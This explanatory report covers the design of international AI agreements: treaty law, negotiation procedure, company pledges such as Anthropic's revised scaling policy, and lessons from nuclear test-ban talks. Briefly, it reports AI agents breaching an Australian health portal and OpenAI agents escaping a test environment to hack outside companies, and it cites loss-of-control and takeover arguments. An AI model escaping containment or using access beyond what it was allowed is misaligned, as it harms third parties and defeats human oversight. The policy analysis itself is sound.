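# Diplomatic capacity and treaty design for advanced AI

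## What is an international agreement on AI, and what does making one involve?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, will develop or use AI. It can be as modest as a promise to contact each other when something goes wrong, or as demanding as a limit on how powerful AI systems may be. The more ambitious proposals mostly concern general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, which can handle many kinds of task. Companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google today, are called frontier developers.

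To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, and the total for the whole run is the model's training compute. This is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single multiplication or addition. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in 100 days. Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but drafters of AI rules like it because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

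One reason for states to make agreements on AI is that some of its harms already cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal there. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more generally that even well-governed states stay exposed, because AI systems run on data flows, infrastructure and supply chains that states share. The larger worry is loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt mainly because of misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the possibility that such a system takes over. A disaster of that kind would not stay in the country that built the system. Yet a state that holds back alone may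 fall behind, and one that has promised to hold back may be tempted to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. An incident like the Australian one might call for only a hotline and some liability rules, while the loss-of-control argument, for those who accept it, calls for limits that every leading AI state keeps.

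### Four kinds of instrument

A treaty is the most formal option. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules for making and ending treaties, defines one as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". An accord, a protocol or an exchange of notes can therefore be a treaty, whatever its title. A companion convention of 1986 covers agreements with international organisations. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. It does not bind anyone else without their consent, so if three countries agree to limit AI, a fourth remains legally free to carry on. One treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention.

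No world police force enforces treaties, so the consequences of a breach depend mostly on the other parties. Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one side of a two-party treaty violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. With more parties, ending it takes the unanimous agreement of the rest, though a party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend its own obligations, a rule that would matter for limits on AI. States can also retaliate. The American Society of International Law's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation* recounts how the United States took countermeasures against France over a breach of a 1946 air services agreement, and how an arbitral tribunal upheld them.

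The United States, the country that matters most here, has never ratified the Vienna Convention. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as customary international law, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them out of a sense of legal duty. One witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate disagrees in important respects. American lawyers also use "treaty" more narrowly, for agreements that go to the Senate. The president makes most of the country's international commitments without submitting them to the Senate, and many of them, known as executive agreements, are just as binding internationally.

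A political commitment is a public undertaking by states that is not legally binding. A government that breaks one faces no legal claim, but it loses credibility, and the other parties may stop keeping their commitments. Mulligan notes that states can still have significant moral and political incentives to comply. The US and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but so far no treaty underlies it.

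A technical standard is a specification that engineers can follow, for example on how to label AI-made images so that any software recognises the label. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish standards, but following them is voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty requires it. Any penalty then comes from that law, contract or treaty. Shared measurements can still be useful groundwork. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a common classification of AI risks, using the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear accidents as its reference point.

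A company pledge commits only the company that makes it, and the company can usually rewrite it. A company that breaks its pledge damages its reputation and may be sued if customers or investors relied on the pledge. A frontier developer also cannot become a party to a treaty under the Vienna Convention, which covers only states. If governments agree to cap training compute, each must make its own developers comply.

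### The life of a treaty

Work on an agreement begins well before formal talks, in pre-negotiation, when officials study the options, settle what their own government wants and sound out the other side. Even two governments that only want to warn each other about AI accidents need much of this preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Technical advisers have to work out what a reportable incident looks like in practice. Intelligence analysts estimate what the other country has built and whether it could hide a violation. Diplomats who already know their counterparts can quietly find out what the other side might accept.

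The government then gives its delegation a negotiating mandate, which sets out what the delegation may offer, accept and refuse. Governments do this in different ways, but the American procedure is public and unusually detailed. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) requires written authorisation from the Secretary of State, or an officer the Secretary has empowered, before anyone holds even exploratory discussions on a significant agreement. The office that wants to negotiate writes an action memorandum and clears it with the department's lawyers, its congressional liaison staff and any agency with a substantial interest, such as Defense or Commerce. It attaches a legal analysis and any draft text. If the agreement would cost more than the approved budget allows, the memorandum must explain the plan for consulting the White House budget office. Permission to negotiate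 does not include permission to sign, and negotiators may not present anything beyond their instructions as American policy. The work is partly bureaucratic, because someone has to get several departments with different interests to agree on one position, and to revise it as the talks develop.

Negotiators and lawyers do most of their visible work during drafting. When the United States proposes an agreement, its negotiators usually supply the first draft, send any counterproposal home and wait for instructions, according to the State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025). Treaty lawyers check the drafts, the other side's proposals and the delegation's own position papers, a role already described in the State Department's *Responsibilities of the Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs* (1985). Language officers certify that the two language versions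 mean the same thing, because each authenticated version carries equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise. If the English and Chinese texts of a treaty set slightly different caps on training compute, the parties could dispute which developers had broken it. Negotiators also need technical advisers close at hand, because they may give up part of a definition without realising what it covered. The states then adopt the text, either by consent of everyone who took part in drawing it up or, at an international conference, normally by a two-thirds vote.

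Under the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign a treaty for their country without proof of authority. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document that names the person and authorises them to sign. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) advises governments to name at least two people in the document, in case one cannot attend.

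In most treaties with many parties, signature is a statement of intent. The state does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty, which is its formal consent to the obligations. The gap between signing and ratifying gives it time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and they can attach conditions that the president has to accept in order to ratify. Because legislators can shape a treaty in this way, experienced negotiators consult them early, and the State Department tells its officers to do so. After approval at home, the government still has to exchange the instrument of ratification with the other party or deposit it with the treaty's custodian, who for more than 550 treaties is the UN Secretary-General.

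A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have consented to it. Lawyers draft the condition for this, but choosing the condition takes political judgement. The International Criminal Court's statute needed ratification by any 60 states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states. The *Signature and Ratification Guide* (2024) from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for that treaty, still described its entry into force as a future event. Naming the indispensable states ensures that the treaty never binds some of them while leaving the others free, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty. Either the United States or China could likewise block an AI treaty that needed both to ratify before it entered into force.

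Once the treaty is in force, most of the work passes from diplomats to legislators, regulators and inspectors. Some provisions bind the United States internationally but cannot be enforced in its courts until Congress passes a law, as Mulligan explains. Agencies need money and staff to collect reports, and analysts have to judge whether other countries' reports are true. Negotiators do not always work out these arrangements in advance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, left its parties to develop a procedure for handling violations, and they adopted a detailed one in 1992.

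Treaties on a fast-moving technology will need amending. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so two versions can be in force at once. That would be awkward for a limit on training compute, which may need revision as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Drafters can write a faster amendment procedure into the treaty, but they need technical advisers to tell them which numbers are likely to go out of date.

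A state may withdraw from a treaty as its terms provide, or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. Governments that signed an AI treaty because they expected rapid progress would have trouble using that argument, so their lawyers should settle the terms of exit at the start. A government that is thinking of leaving will also need its intelligence and technical staff again, to find out whether its suspicions about the other side are correct.

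### The parts of diplomatic capacity

Diplomatic capacity is the trained staff, technical advisers, institutions, contacts and records that a government uses to prepare, negotiate and carry out agreements. A government can have some of these and lack others. For example, a country may have excellent AI researchers but nobody who has ever drafted a verification clause, or experienced negotiators but nobody who can tell them how a proposed limit would affect a training run. Even a well-staffed government may decide that it does not want an agreement.

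Trained staff means negotiators, treaty lawyers and language specialists who have done the job before. Technical advisers must be available to the delegation during the talks, because a report commissioned the year before cannot cover a new counterproposal. Triolo thought that even an incident hotline would probably need dedicated technical staff. Institutions are the offices that produce a mandate, keep the legislature informed and later enforce the result. A state with weak institutions may be shut out altogether. The United Nations handbook quotes the Secretary-General as saying that many countries cannot take full part in treaties because they lack expertise and resources, particularly when the treaties require new national laws.

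Contacts are working relationships that let officials test an idea before either government has to take an official position on it. They take years to build and can disappear when a few people change jobs. Records are easier to overlook, but a new delegation can learn from them what its predecessors offered and why the other side refused. They can also matter in law, because the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consult a treaty's preparatory work if its wording proves ambiguous. A government that kept poor notes of the negotiations will have less to show them.

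## Can AI companies' own policy teams write the rules between countries?

Policy teams at frontier AI developers already do some of a diplomat's work. They draft company safety rules, lobby legislators and meet foreign officials. The companies' executives now go to summits too. At the 2026 G7 meeting in Évian, France, AI executives sat at the leaders' table, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). These companies also know their own models far better than any foreign ministry does, so governments might save time by letting them work out the rules and then signing the result.

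The argument against this has five premises:

1. Companies have no power to conclude treaties.
2. Their staff answer to a board of directors, which can change its mind.
3. They cannot offer what states trade in negotiations, such as relief from export controls or sanctions, or access to state facilities.
4. They cannot bind or inspect their foreign rivals.
5. They have a financial interest in the outcome.

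All five are broadly true, but the first proves less than it seems to, and the third and fourth do most of the work.

### Signing and drafting

A document signed by OpenAI and a Chinese developer would at most be a contract, because companies cannot enter into treaties on their own behalf. They can still help write one. A government may adopt a text that a company drafted, and it may give full powers, the formal authority to represent it in making a treaty, to anyone it likes, including an Anthropic employee. That employee would then work under the government's mandate and could not go beyond it.

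Developers could also make a private agreement among themselves. Legislators in the New York State Assembly (2026) asked for one in September, because they expected AI to move faster than governments could act. They wanted all the frontier companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify, though they did not see it as a replacement for state, federal or international action. Even a private agreement may need help from at least one government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

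### Staff who answer to a board

Anthropic has advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives". According to Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, the hire will design tests of what the company's model Claude can do in those fields, plan how to prevent misuse, and run the emergency response when the company detects escalating queries. Applicants need at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI reportedly advertised a nearly identical job covering biological and chemical risks. Sofi likens these specialists to the verification officers of an arms control treaty, except that they report to a board and a chief executive.

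The comparison is a little loose, since a treaty inspector checks whether a country is keeping an agreement, while Anthropic's specialist tests one company's product for that company. But Sofi is right that the results go to the company. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, cannot make Anthropic submit its tests for outside review or disclose the results. Anthropic would have to volunteer them, or a member government would have to demand them under its own law. California and the European Union already require developers to publish their plans for managing risk, and New York will do so from 2027, but Sofi finds that none of these laws specifically addresses the weapons tests.

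A company can also change its rules without the consent of anyone outside it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it will take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

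Observers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Sofi calls the old pledge binding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. In the first version, this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version widened it. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The new policy also still includes two promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, though only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it, because they preferred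 an honest policy to one the company would not follow, and because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

A foreign government would care more about how easily the revision happened than about whether it was sensible. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Governments leave treaties too, but they must usually give the other parties notice, and those parties have the right to suspend their own obligations after a serious breach. If China had made a concession in return for Anthropic's pledge, it would have had no right to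 advance notice and no remedy.

### What states have to trade

Negotiators usually get a concession by giving one. A Chinese delegation asked to limit training might well ask for easier access to advanced chips in return, and only the US government can relax American export controls. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with stronger protection against model theft. But if Beijing offered to cancel a large training run in exchange for chips, Anthropic would have no power to accept or refuse. It also has no say over sanctions or over whether foreign inspectors may enter a government laboratory.

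Companies can offer a foreign government access to their models or a data centre in its country, and they can stop their own training runs at once, which no legislature can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a pause could have some value in a negotiation if the company's government backed it.

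The government may have different plans, however. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* adds that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A foreign diplomat who relied on Anthropic's position to predict American policy would have badly misjudged it.

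Some safety measures are also beyond what a company can promise by itself. When Anthropic (2026) explained its new policy, it cited a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's most demanding standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND described meeting this standard as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. An agreement about who may hold very powerful models would have to address theft, and Anthropic and the state need each other's help to prevent it.

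### Rivals abroad

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. American companies could try to solve this among themselves, with some help on competition law, but they have far fewer options when the rival is Chinese. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. A company in that position can close the accounts and complain in public, but it cannot inspect the start-ups' data centres.

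Many people inside the companies seem to accept that the international part of the problem needs a government. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) quotes their request for government support for "an international effort" and reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

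Amodei's own plan has the same limit. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can catch up. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
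- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step needs other companies. The third needs governments, and it was poorly received. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Beijing's reading is understandable, since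 Amodei wanted chip restrictions alongside the slowdown. An American envoy might have met the same refusal, but could have sounded out Chinese officials privately first and, with the right mandate, offered to negotiate over the chip restrictions.

Later that month, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *Robust Internal Control* that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". In it, American companies make promises to their own president, and it places no duty on any developer in China. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed Anthropic's voluntary actions. Legislation could make those practices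 compulsory in the United States, but regulating China's developers would still be up to China's government.

### An interest in the outcome

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that froze the ranking would suit whichever company was at the top, but it could also hurt a company about to go public, because investors pay for growth. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* confirms that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering, though the company said any sale would depend on market conditions.

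Every delegation represents an interest, and American trade negotiators routinely fight for American companies, so having an interest does not disqualify a negotiator. But a government is supposed to weigh the interests of AI companies against everyone else's, and voters can remove it if it does this badly. A company's policy team has no such duty to the public, and people in other countries have even less power over it than people in its own country do.

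The conflict does the most harm when a company also supplies the measurements. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed certain capability thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund observe that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A treaty with similar thresholds would create the same incentive for every developer it covered. Williams and Freund also note that the new policy still relies largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and review of its risk reports by outside experts is required only under narrow conditions.

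People may not believe an AI company even when it is honest. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts to rate different groups on qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information. The private sector came last, with 2.54 out of 5, and academic researchers came first, with 3.67. The survey had only 17 respondents, few of them from companies, so the exact figures mean little. But the low rating is consistent with the project's interviews, in which experts complained that commercial incentives discourage companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing details of their models.

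In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues that companies cannot regulate themselves out of a race they expect to lose if they stop first. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits this sounds outlandish. One can accept his argument without accepting the proposal, because a developer owned by the EU would have its own interest in any agreement with the United States or China.

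### What companies know and governments do not

Goldstein, on the other side, thinks Washington is years away from a consensus on AI security and that only the companies creating the risks can contain them. He wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to form a coalition with shared reporting requirements, common tests and uniform security practices. They would also fund an independent research centre and bring in career specialists in chemical and biological weapons. He hopes to eventually see a new kind of arms control "driven by AI companies". He calls his plan a long shot and concedes that it might fail over monitoring and verification.

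The complaint that governments are slow is fair. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the meeting of AI and politics to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to hurry Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Companies can agree on common tests or let evaluators in while a legislature is still holding hearings. But Goldstein's precedent for agreement with China is the way the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union contained the risk of nuclear war. He also quotes Altman's proposal for an advanced AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members are states. His argument supports a large role for companies within the United States, but a much smaller one in dealing with Beijing.

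Technical knowledge is the better reason to involve companies. Anthropic's experience with its own capability thresholds is an example that treaty drafters should study. The company thought that when a model reached a preset level, such as being able to help produce biological weapons, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade others to act. The levels proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A diplomat could easily write "models able to assist in making biological weapons" into a treaty without realising that nobody can yet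 measure this reliably.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how an industry can contribute that sort of knowledge. Some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products (a solvent used in ink can also be used to make mustard gas), so the treaty's inspectors needed access to commercial plants. Plant owners worried about losing trade secrets. During the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, advised US negotiators on how inspections could work without exposing those secrets. In 1989 the Australian government brought officials and chemical companies together at a conference in Canberra, and around that time several governments ran trial inspections at working plants with the owners' cooperation. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 with an annex on protecting confidential information. The association later lobbied the US Senate to approve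 it, partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

Governments did the negotiating throughout, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Chemical manufacturers made their money from pesticides, plastics and solvents, so a ban on chemical weapons meant only paperwork and occasional inspections for them. But a cap on training compute would restrict the main product of OpenAI or Anthropic. Their advice on how to count compute, or how an inspector could check a data centre without seeing trade secrets, may be as useful as the chemical industry's was, but what they say about how high to set the cap deserves much more suspicion.

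Which employees a company sends also matters. Some of the experts Ebner and colleagues consulted complained that companies usually send policy or diplomatic representatives to informal talks rather than the engineers who design the systems. The researchers recommend giving priority to model-development teams. Their evidence is the opinions of a small group, and they did not compare meetings with and without engineers. They also admit that they found no specific way to get engineers to attend. Engineers work for the same company as the policy team and often own shares in it, so the conflict of interest remains. The recommendation still makes sense for the narrower purpose of learning how a system works. It is also a reason not to use policy teams as substitute diplomats, since even researchers who want companies to take part would rather hear from engineers. The same researchers want AI governance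 to aim eventually for binding regulation, and they warn that companies can revoke voluntary commitments at any time.

### Dividing the work

Suppose the United States and China wanted to warn each other whenever an AI agent escaped a test and attacked outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July. OpenAI's engineers could explain what they could learn from their logs in the first few hours and how often false alarms might occur. They could suggest a definition of "escape", then rehearse the procedure with officials and report what went wrong. Companies in both countries might agree on a common form for incident reports before their governments had agreed on anything else. The experts in the Geneva survey rated incident reporting and shared risk classifications among the most feasible areas for cooperation, and sharing advanced model details among the least.

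A government, rather than OpenAI, would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a particular escape, because a warning might reveal a weakness in other American systems as well as OpenAI's. The government would also have to compel reports from developers that would rather keep quiet. If China reported no incidents for a year, American intelligence analysts would have to judge whether any had occurred.

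A limit on training leaves even more of the work to governments. Companies can estimate what a proposed cap would cost, point out loopholes, host trial inspections much as chemical plants did, and stay under the cap before any law requires it. But only governments can offer export licences in exchange for a Chinese limit, secure access to Chinese data centres, or decide how to respond when the other side cheats. Governments also have to set the level of the cap, which requires technical advisers who do not work for the companies. Without such advisers, the American delegation may not notice when a developer objects to a cap to protect its next product.

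## What did skilled negotiation contribute to earlier arms control treaties?

The nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow are a good test of whether diplomatic capacity matters, because the United States has since released many of the telegrams, transcripts and instructions. People who worked in that field don't attribute every outcome to expertise. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) conclude that the main obstacles to checking compliance were political, both at home and abroad. If so, good negotiators should have mattered a lot at some points and hardly at all at others.

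### The nuclear test ban

By the mid-1950s, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had made a ban on testing a popular cause, but a ban on underground tests would be hard to verify. Radioactive debris and sound waves reveal a test in the air or the sea, while the only distant sign of a deep underground test is a tremor, which a small earthquake can also cause. Scientists had almost no data for telling the two apart. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), only one contained underground explosion had taken place before the talks began, an American test called RAINIER with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

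In April 1958 President Eisenhower suggested that technical experts meet before any negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, answered that a ban was a political question. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans took it to mean that the experts would find out whether one was feasible. The delegations that met in Geneva on 1 July reflected these different interpretations. Three scientists represented the United States, advised by about a dozen physicists and seismologists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet team included Semyen Tsarapkin, a very senior diplomat.

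The experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it drop at some. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations for underground tests. The Western scientists objected that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the leader of the British team, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. After seven weeks the conference recommended a system based on his plan, but it did not settle who would decide when to send inspectors.

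Many observers thought the Soviets had manoeuvred the United States into a test ban. The day after the Geneva conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller complained that nobody at the conference had discussed deliberate cheating. A senior American diplomat might not have changed the result, but would probably have warned Washington that it would face pressure to sign a ban if the conference reported that one could be verified.

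In January 1959 the American negotiators reported that new underground tests in Nevada suggested earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size were ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had assumed. The Soviets refused to consider the data because the instruments differed from those agreed in Geneva. Albert Latter of RAND also calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity could produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker than it otherwise would. The American physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the cavity theory, thought the Russians seemed stunned that anyone believed them capable of cheating on such a scale.

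Some of the discouraging evidence was wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero, as seismologists had realised by the early 1970s. The United States had plenty of technical advisers at this point, but their advice made a treaty harder to reach.

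Even a limit that both sides accepted could have misfired. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that registered above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviets accepted the figure, though they also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American seismologists then believed that magnitude (m) depended on explosive yield in kilotons (Y) like this:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

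At magnitude 4.75 the formula gives about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A magnitude of 4.75 therefore corresponds to roughly 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the treaty would have let the Americans test bombs about four times as powerful, which neither delegation intended. In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT, and the signal was as strong as the Americans expected from five kilotons in Nevada. This hinted at the problem, but Latter did not believe the report because it came without confirming details. If the two countries' seismologists had regularly exchanged data, they might have caught the problem.

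Inspections were harder to agree on than the threshold. An inspector could look for evidence at the site of a suspicious tremor, but the Soviets feared espionage. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By late 1962 it had lowered that number to eight to ten, while Khrushchev offered two or three. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten.

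By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow was still offering three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. More sensitive instruments could even have increased the number of doubtful cases. In March 1962 British and American officials estimated that existing Western instruments would detect about 125 shallow seismic events a year in the Soviet Union, and the proposed Geneva network about 1,000, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962).

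Closing the gap of four inspections might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive test ban. Richards and Zavales judge that Kennedy lacked the Senate votes for one, whatever number of inspections the two sides agreed on. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also insist on a moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to Moscow with instructions to try for a full ban but settle for a partial one. The talks opened on 15 July and produced a treaty by 25 July. It had five short articles, no inspections, and almost the same wording as a draft that Western governments had proposed the previous August. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests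 as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963.

The next serious attempt at a full ban was better prepared. Sweden proposed a group of experts at the disarmament conference in Geneva, which created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The group spent twenty years designing and testing a worldwide seismic network, though for most of that time there were no treaty talks. When governments negotiated from 1994 to 1996, the chair of the verification working group gave seven colleagues separate parts of the rules to work on, the Acronym Institute reports. The resulting network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and the primary ones alone should detect more than the 170-station system of 1960 would have been expected to. The treaty is still not in force, which UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes to political and institutional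 obstacles rather than the science.

### Three warnings for AI

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, in which each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. He assumes that both governments would rather be warned than surprised, and he admits that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have no reason to join.

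His first warning is that evidence of compliance tends to reveal secrets. Records proving that a data centre stayed below the limit might also show how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, or which sites do military work. The second is that better monitoring can mean better spying. AI tools that spot a hidden training run can also work out a developer's research schedule from harmless-looking reports, including old stored ones. The third is that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Setting off a bomb in a cavity does muffle the blast, but opponents of the test ban assumed that cheating this way would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret.

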